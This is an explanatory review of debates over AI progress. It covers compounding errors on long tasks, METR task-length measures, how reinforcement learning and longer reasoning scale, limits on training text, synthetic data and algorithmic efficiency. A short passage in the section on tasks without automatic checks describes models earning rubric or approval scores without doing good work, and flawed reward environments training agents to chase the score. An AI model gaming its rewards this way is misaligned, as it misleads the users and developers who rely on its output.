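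The formula assumes, as Sinha and colleagues state, that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened earlier, and that the model never fixes a mistake. Real errors may come in clusters. If a model gets every step wrong on one task in a hundred and every step right on the rest, its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it completes 99% of its 100-step tasks instead of the 37% the formula predicts. A model that fixes its mistakes will also do better than predicted, while one that gets worse as it goes along will do worse.

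Returns on compute still diminish despite compounding, though the paper's title might suggest otherwise. Suppose for illustration that errors per step fell by 29% for each tenfold increase in compute, as the reducible loss does on the original Chinchilla constants. Each tenfold increase would then let a model complete tasks 1.4 times as long, and doubling the length would take about a hundred times the compute. Gains in task length wouldn't shrink from one tenfold increase to the next, as gains in loss do, but the gain from each additional operation would still shrink.

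Sinha and colleagues make a narrower claim. Suppose the length of task that models can complete half the time doubles at regular intervals. Accuracy per step then rises by less with each doubling, from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% as the length goes from one step to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Slowing gains on short tests are therefore compatible with exponential growth in task length, but they don't prove that such growth is happening. That has to be measured separately.

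### The running-sum experiment

To measure how well models carry out known instructions in a simple case, Sinha and colleagues gave them a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure came from not carrying out the instructions correctly.

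They first gave one word per turn to models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, gave the right total less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the improvement with size did not seem to shrink. The researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

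Constant accuracy would not explain such an early collapse, because a model that is right 99% of the time should last 69 turns. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors these answers contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly may follow mistakes with more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct, but they still got worse when some were wrong.

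The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Reasoning also helped in a test of how many words a model could add in a single turn and still be correct at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could add more than 100. Pretraining loss would not reveal this large gain in ability either.

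Among the leading models of the time, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 9,800 steps, Claude one in 1,900 and Gemini one in 540. All three would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, so their scores would hardly differ.

This is good evidence that short tests can hide large differences, but it is a poor guide to the models' value, because a few lines of ordinary software can add 2,000 numbers without error. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long work in the real world, where a model also has to choose among many actions and several plans may be correct. But they also found self-conditioning on more realistic tests of agents, so the weakness isn't limited to addition.

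### GPT-5 and the choice of yardstick

GPT-5 got five times as far as its nearest rival on that test, yet its release in August 2025 had been a disappointment. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, reports that Marcus called it "underwhelming" and blamed it for a fall in technology shares. Marcus said that OpenAI had basically sold GPT-5 as artificial general intelligence. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the release.

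GPT-5 looked much better on METR's measure of task length. METR times people on a range of programming and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. By this measure, GPT-5 could handle tasks 45 times as long as GPT-4 could, although pretraining had probably improved little. Its tasks were also 4.5 times as long as those o1 had managed only eight months earlier. Marcus was comparing GPT-5 with what its maker had promised, and METR was comparing it with earlier models, so both could be right.

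Progress over the same years can look almost flat on older benchmarks. On MMLU, the set of exam questions used to test Chinchilla in 2022, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years later. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. The gap to that ceiling fell by about half, from roughly 7 points to 3. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test from early 2025, the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in about a year. The choice of benchmark can therefore support an argument for either a plateau or rapid progress.

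Epoch AI got similarly mixed results when it looked for an acceleration using four measures. Three showed one around the arrival of reasoning models, but the fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, did not. That test allows five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

METR's measure has the advantage of no maximum score, but it becomes imprecise when models solve its hardest tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The hardest tasks took people about 30 hours, and longer ones are expensive to add. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

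The estimated rate of growth is also uncertain. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first reported that the length of tasks models can complete doubled every 7 months, and later put the doubling time at about 3.5 months for recent models. Over two years, task length would grow about 11-fold at the first rate and more than 100-fold at the second.

People also misread the numbers. Twelve hours is how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can work, and the model fails half of such tasks. If the compounding formula held, a model that succeeds at 50% of 12-hour tasks would succeed at 80% of tasks that take just under 4 hours and 99% of tasks that take about 10 minutes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected early on when people read METR's first study as a forecast of general intelligence within five years.

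The tasks are tidier than most work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such charts greatly overstate what models can do inside real organisations, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some support to the first claim. In October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These rates are well below what a 12-hour task length would suggest, even though the agents used newer models than Opus 4.6. But the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23% in March, so performance on these messier tasks is also improving fast.

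METR tried to deal with the problem in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities still grew exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results roughly match Marcus's 2024 prediction that gains would be largest where software can check the answer.

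### How reliable models were in late 2026

These measures show how often models fail at whole tasks, but none of them counts invented facts, so they can't confirm or refute Cadwalladr's complaint that models still make things up.

OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is a large improvement, but the agents still fail at about two out of three such tasks, so someone needs to check their work.

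An average score also doesn't show whether a model's errors are consistent or random. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails the same 3%, it will answer the other 97% correctly every time. If it instead has an independent 3% chance of failing on each try at any question, it will answer a given question correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time. Random errors may be worse for a user than a fixed gap in knowledge, because answering a question correctly once doesn't guarantee that the model will do so again.

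Naam's case against METR's chart is partly about how reliably agents complete tasks. Naam reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict.

Cadwalladr was therefore right that people can't simply trust the output, and this remained true a year later with much stronger models. She was wrong to treat it as a sign that the technology hadn't arrived. A model that fails unpredictably can still prove theorems if a program checks the proofs, or write drafts for an expert to correct. Unpredictable failures are a problem when neither a program nor an expert can easily check the work, which is often true of work that needs judgement. METR also found models weaker at this kind of work.

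## Returns from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 can do much more. OpenAI achieved most of this improvement by training o3 with reinforcement learning and letting it reason at length before it answers. If these methods can make up for smaller gains from pretraining, the third step of the sceptics' argument fails.

### Learning from scored attempts

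Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used it to train models on mathematics problems. In their standard setup, each training step went as follows:

1. The computer drew 48 problems from a collection of about 53,000.
2. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens for the solution.
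3. A program compared each final answer with the known one and scored the attempt +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. (For programming problems, it ran the code on tests.)
4. The computer subtracted the average score of the 16 attempts from each score. The result, called the advantage, is positive for attempts that did better than usual on that problem.
5. A gradient step made the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in the other attempts less likely.

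Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average score is −0.5, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has −0.5. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem would produce a success in only 1.6% of groups of 16. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel therefore describes the method as a way of generating data. The company uses compute to find good attempts and then trains the model to predict them, which works only if the model already has some chance of producing one.

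Generating the attempts uses most of the hardware. In a typical run with 80 GPUs, Khatri and colleagues used 64 to generate attempts and 16 to update the parameters.

The score depends only on the final answer, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. If checking a result or trying a second method leads to more right answers, the updates make those habits more common. These habits also take more tokens. Later reasoning can build on earlier reasoning, so the model can make good use of far more inference compute on a hard question.

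### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 problems and measured the pass rate on them, the share of attempts that were right. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling. At *C*mid the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the rise is. The table uses invented values (*R*₀ = 30%, *A* = 65%, *C*mid = 5,000 GPU-hours, *B* = 1) and compares the curve with one that gains the same number of points from every tenfold increase:

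| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Constant gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| 5,000 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 50,000 | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| 500,000 | 64.7% | 76.1% |
| 5,000,000 | 65.0% | 90.5% |

Pretraining power laws also have a limit, the irreducible loss, which comes from the text. In reinforcement learning, the ceiling is well below a perfect score and comes from the model, the data and the training method. A power law's gains are largest at the start, while an S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

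The choice of formula affects forecasts. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted a power law and an S-curve to the first half of the run, leaving out the first 1,500 hours. The power law predicted that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%, and the S-curve predicted 64.5%. The run levelled off near 65%. The two formulas become nearly identical close to the ceiling, so a power law works there, but by then the developer has already paid for most of the run.

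With a fixed method, reinforcement learning can nearly plateau while the model still gets many problems wrong. But a better method can raise the ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs differed by only about two points. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

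*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) sorts such changes into two groups. Better data, more accurate checking and longer context can raise the best performance a model can reach, while the order of the problems and the number of attempts mainly change how fast it gets there. A flat curve from one run therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning has no more gains to offer, just as the flattening of a single pretraining run is weak evidence about the next one.

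### What later experiments found

It is hard to tell early in training where gains from reinforcement learning will level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of the open model Qwen3-14B on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. Over the first 200 steps, an S-curve and a line with constant gains per tenfold increase in compute often fitted about equally well. They then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the line, while the mixed run flattened, as expected from the S-curve. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning.

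In April 2026, Meta reported that its Muse Spark model's pass rate and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts both rose in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps. The model also improved on tasks it had not trained on. Meta was reporting on its own product, though, and the straight line doesn't rule out the gains levelling off with more training.

Whether returns look predictable also depends on how performance is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained game-playing agents, not language models, and found that the average reward was hard to predict. They also compared agents in pairs on the same game levels and gave them Elo scores, as in chess. These scores rose by 224 points in one game and 241 in the other for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, the agent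 with ten times the compute would win about 80% of such comparisons. But in one game the best model size did not always grow with compute, and the researchers doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much reinforcement learning depends on pretraining, using chess because they could vary both. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them on examples of reasoning, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more games also improved faster. As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model trained on mathematical text showed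 the same dependence on pretraining.

On this evidence, reinforcement learning can compensate for slow progress in pretraining for a while, but it also yields more when the pretraining is better. A company that neglected its base models for years would probably get less and less from reinforcement learning.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. One test is to allow many attempts per problem. The most common result in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, especially in mathematics, was that the trained model was right more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems than the base model when both had 1,024 attempts at each. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

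They also found that the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model could never have found those strategies. In the chess experiments, training brought out correct moves that had almost never appeared before on hard puzzles, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

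Reinforcement learning therefore seems to do some of both, but to improve reliability more often. That still helps someone who asks a question once and needs the right answer.

### The price of longer answers

The best published comparison of the two methods comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who read the slopes off OpenAI's own graphs. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written in November 2025, relies mainly on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students:

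| What OpenAI increased | Increase in compute | Score on AIME | Points per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference compute, o1 | 100 times | about 20% to 80% | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 times | about 33% to 66% | 17 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 to o3 | 10,000 times | about 26% to 88% | 16 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same inference slope as o1 on another version of AIME, and so did several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Ord notes that for other combinations of model and test, scores level off below 80% or the slope is worse.

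Returns on inference compute diminish too, since the tenth unit of compute adds much less than the second. At o1's slope, doubling the compute adds about 9 percentage points of accuracy, so going from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much compute. If an answer costs one cent at 20% accuracy, it costs a dollar at 80%, and the cost per right answer rises from 5 cents to $1.25. The company or its customer pays for this compute again with every question.

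Extra tokens also help less when the model is working on the wrong idea. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined AI agents assigned to improve other models by further training. One agent used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as a simpler one. Each extra point on the trained model's score took 3.7 million tokens on school mathematics and 0.9 million on short programming problems. On AIME, 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agent had spent them refining its first strategy when it needed a different one.

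### Ord's case against reinforcement learning

Ord's main claim is that reinforcement learning is a poor way to turn compute into ability. On AIME, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised scores about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so a gain that takes 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning. By this estimate, ten times the reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer. Ord points out that o3, with about ten times o1's reinforcement learning, matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 also matched o3 with a third of the tokens, but this doesn't confirm the pattern because Ord used the pattern to infer GPT-5's training compute.

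He also argues that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor and found that training had improved the score only a little at the same answer length. The larger gain came from answers about 30 times as long, which the training had taught the model to produce.

Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. A rough calculation shows where such a figure could come from. In pretraining, 10,000 tokens of text provide 10,000 corrections, which carry about 13,000 bits of information at GPT-4's loss of 0.91 on OpenAI's code. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of 10,000 tokens ends in one verdict, right or wrong, which carries at most one bit, and only 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds 1% of the time.

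Some bits are more useful than others, however. Many of the bits in ordinary text only record which of several equally good words the writer chose, while the verdict on an attempt records whether the model did what people wanted. The calculation helps explain why reinforcement learning needs so many attempts, but it can't show how useful they are.

The last part of the argument is about cost. Reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies had used so little of it. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, it took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. The next table follows Ord's reasoning, with pretraining set at 1:

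| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

If Ord is right about the slope, each row adds roughly the same gain. xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached the third row, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind. He expected perhaps another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before the method became too expensive. After that, further gains would have to come from longer answers, and the industry might be losing its ability to turn compute into intelligence.

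### Replies and the record since

Inefficient training can still be worth paying for because, as Patel argues, a company trains a model once and then spreads the cost over billions of uses. Suppose that pretraining and reinforcement learning cost $1 billion each, and that answering customers' questions will cost $15 billion. By Ord's exchange rate, ten times the reinforcement learning would add $9 billion to the training bill but save $10 billion, because the model would need only a third of the tokens for the same accuracy. The next tenfold increase would cost $90 billion and save little more than $3 billion. Heavy use therefore justifies more reinforcement learning, but only up to a point.

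Ord's slopes also describe one company's methods in 2024 and 2025, mostly on one kind of mathematics. Khatri and colleagues reached higher ceilings through better methods as well as more compute, and a company that finds such an improvement doesn't need to make an inefficient method a million times larger. Developers can also train for accuracy and brevity together, although brevity may reduce accuracy somewhat. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta penalized Muse Spark during training for using too many reasoning tokens.

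Events in 2026 contradict Ord's broader worry more than his measurements. Pretraining, which he had described as stalled, began improving quickly again at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations of training compute in total, which is less than ten times the roughly 10²⁵ that Ord gave for the pretraining of earlier models. That total is too small to include another thousandfold or millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, so the newer models must have improved in other ways. His doubts about scaling up the existing method that far could still be right.

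METR also studied progress inside Anthropic, and Mowshowitz summarizes its November 2026 report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. These findings cover all of Anthropic's methods together, not reinforcement learning alone. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version of the report.

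### Whether the new methods count as scaling

The dispute over scaling is partly about what the word means. In 2022, Marcus objected to scaling laws for word prediction, and the progress of 2024 and 2025 came mostly from sources other than that kind of scaling. If scaling means getting better results by using more compute, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning clearly count, and their returns follow similarly regular curves. Ord uses this broader sense when he writes that reinforcement learning let the scaling era continue. But in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he also complains that companies advertised the new reasoning abilities and played down the end of rapid growth in pretraining.

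Neither side should get to choose what "diminishing returns" means after seeing the results. The record supports the sceptics' claim that scaling pretraining was no longer enough. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The same figures are evidence against the claim that generative AI had stopped improving, because the new methods more than made up for the slowdown. The third step of the argument was therefore wrong for those two years, at least about sources of improvement.

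Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl took a more careful view in December 2024, when doubts about pretraining were at their height. In their essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which Willison (2024) quotes and summarizes, they expected longer reasoning to help with problems that have clear right answers, such as mathematics and programming. They saw little reason for it to help much with writing or translation. For example, a model that doesn't know the idioms of a rarely written language can't work them out by reasoning.

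They also advised readers to give less weight to what industry insiders say, because insiders have a commercial interest in optimism. This was good advice about pretraining, but the insiders were right that models as a whole would keep improving. The three authors did not predict that improvement would end, and they thought reasoning models already seemed more reliable.

### Tasks without an automatic check

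The limits they described were still visible in 2025. In *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel that the method had "finally worked", given the right feedback. He thought developers had shown this conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics. Epoch AI likewise warned that the acceleration it had measured might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

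Training on checkable tasks alone doesn't reliably improve performance on other tasks. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen and Gemma models after the same training on mathematics, and found that their performance on many other tasks changed in opposite directions. Developers who want better performance in a new field usually have to find a way to score it.

AI companies can pay experts for detailed marking criteria, called rubrics. Patel found job listings for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings and draft market research. Companies can also learn from customers. Patel's *What I learned this week* describes how a company with a programming product can save the version of the code that a user finally accepts, then reward its model for producing something similar, using the user's approval in place of an automatic test.

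Models can more easily earn such scores without doing good work. A user may accept code with a hidden fault, and a report can meet every item on a rubric and still be useless. According to IT之家, Kaplan warns that flawed reward environments can directly train agents to pursue the score instead of the intended goal.

Evidence on how well this works outside mathematics and programming is thin. On METR's longer tasks, models were still weaker where the work needed judgement. In November 2026, Mowshowitz called them "remarkably bad" at writing in *AI #196*, though this is one experienced user's opinion rather than a measurement. Patel expects the method to reach much ordinary office work anyway, because many of its tasks are common enough to justify building training data for each one. He is less confident about jobs that regularly involve problems unlike any in the training data, and he counts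 software engineering among them.

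## Data supply, better methods and the share due to compute

The third step of the sceptics' argument also relies on Sutskever's point that there is only one internet to train on. How soon this limits training depends on how much text the internet holds and whether companies can reuse it or generate more.

### How much human text there is

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast that companies would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. They revised the forecast in 2024, after other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections of books and articles. The new forecast is that the largest training sets will match the usable stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

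They started from Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that 10% to 40% of this text was good enough, and that training on it repeatedly could be equivalent to having three to five times as much. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens, multiplied by four, is about 400 trillion, which is close to their final figure.

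In 2024 the largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens, and they had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach the estimated stock of 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. Ten times as much text would last only 2.6 years longer. New writing would add little, because Villalobos and colleagues expect the web to grow by at most 10% a year.

How close a company is to the limit depends on how it trains its models. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs only 18 trillion tokens, and using all 400 trillion would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. But companies often train a smaller model on far more text. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts the ratio for leading models at up to 100 times Chinchilla's. With the same 10²⁶ operations, a model at 100 times the ratio would have a tenth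 of the parameters and train on ten times the text, or about 180 trillion tokens. Its developer would probably have to repeat good text or find more elsewhere.

Larger models can't make up for missing text for long. Patel calculates from the Chinchilla formula that even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much text to reach the same loss. But there are other sources of data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, contains 3,100 trillion tokens of text, and that its images are equivalent to another 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Much of the unindexed text is private, and a language model may not learn as much from a token of video as from a token of text.

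### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with about 400 training runs and models of up to 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes through the same text were almost as good as new text. One model saw 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained on 178 billion different tokens. Later passes helped less and less. Their fitted formula is

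effective tokens = *U* × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − *e*^(−*R*/15.4))]

where *U* is the number of different tokens and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. For a collection of one trillion tokens, it gives:

| Passes | Tokens seen | Worth in new tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.6 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 15.2 trillion |
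| 100 | 100 trillion | 16.4 trillion |

By the hundredth pass over the same data, the model learns practically nothing from further computation. The ordinary scaling laws contain no such plateau, but a company would reach one if it kept adding compute without new data or a change of method.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how far better methods could lower the loss with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text. With the usual settings, more passes over the text and more parameters eventually made the model overfit. They prevented this by making weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, about 30 times as strong as usual. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the loss further. They estimated that the full combination, taken to its limit, would reach a loss for which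 the standard method needed 5.17 times as much text. A single model one-eighth the size of the group, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

Compute can replace some of the missing text if the developer also changes the method. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to hold for larger collections, but the one they tested was about 90,000 times smaller than the 18 trillion tokens of a Chinchilla-style run at 10²⁶ operations. Even if it does, a fivefold saving covers less than two years of growth at 2.4-fold a year.

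### Text that models write

A company can also have its models write new training text. The best-known warning against this is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues in Nature in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the cycle. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

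Rare patterns disappear first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions some fact, and a perfect model writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case a model trained only on those documents can't learn it. Each later generation of models trained this way will also lack that fact and will lose others.

In that experiment each generation's text replaced the previous generation's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original articles in the mix, the decline was much milder. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) and kept everything, adding each generation's output to all the earlier text. The models then didn't collapse. For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, they could prove why. If new data replaces old, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the first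 error. If the data accumulates, the error is at most

first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds 1.64 times the first error. After ten generations the factors are 10 and 1.55. Experiments with small language models and with models of molecules and images showed the same contrast.

Keeping the human text prevents a collapse, but whether synthetic text is as useful as new human text depends on the kind of synthetic text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures of human and synthetic text. With large data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased web pages, written by a model, and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training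 on ordinary text, and model-written textbooks alone gave notably worse results on many subjects.

Reinforcement learning gets its data from a program that keeps only a model's correct attempts. The same kind of program can filter pretraining text in mathematics and programming, which adds information about correctness that rephrasing can't. Text on history or law has no filter that is as easy to apply.

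Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the leading models' training text is synthetic, or how well synthetic text works at that scale. Patel and Han did not test it, but they warn that if its benefits are limited, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this. So far the evidence is against the sceptics on timing, since the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fell steeply in 2026, the first year of the period in which Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out.

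### Better data or better model design

Sceptics could be wrong about data supply and still be right that adding compute contributed little to the progress since 2024, because better data and better model design also lower the loss.

Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and so on) and a public collection of text, then trained models using combinations of recipe and text. They couldn't compare the models' losses because the models had learned from different text, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

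With 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better design improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two hardly interacted, and adding their effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two gains gives the equivalent of about 44 times the compute, or slightly less than a doubling every year.

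A run of 10¹⁹ operations is tiny. At Chinchilla's ratio it pays for about 290 million parameters and 5.8 billion tokens, and it is ten million times smaller than a run of 10²⁶. Patel and Han give two reasons why the split might be different for large models:

- A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from text that someone has selected carefully. A large one can learn from a mixed collection. If its developer filtered as strictly, the remaining text would run out and the model would have to see it dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality.
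- Much research on model design made large runs possible in the first place, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small run never has these problems, so it gets no benefit from the solutions.

Both suggest that the experiment exaggerates the importance of data. But its small scale also hides one advantage of the newer collections, their size. The 2019 collection had only about 9 billion tokens. That was plenty for these runs, but training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens would have required about 155 passes through it. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is therefore a good measurement for small models, but we can infer little from it about the split at Anthropic or OpenAI.

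### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Other researchers have estimated the combined effect of all improvements in method. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and co-authors estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, a fall by a factor of 2.8 a year. They also found that growth in compute had improved performance more over that period than better methods had.

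A later estimate is about twice as fast. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. They combined many benchmarks into one score and assumed that a model's ability follows

ability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *b* rises as methods improve. At sixfold a year, a run of 10²⁵ operations matches one of about 2 × 10²⁷ from three years earlier. Because this study measures ability instead of loss, it can also pick up improvements in later training, which may account for some of the difference.

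Neither study measures better methods directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual procedure to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. Any improvement that training compute doesn't explain counts as algorithmic progress, whether it comes from cleverer training, better data or anything else a company pays for outside the final run.

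Both estimates also assume that an improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, which they assessed only from published papers, added less than another tenfold, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain apparently unexplained.

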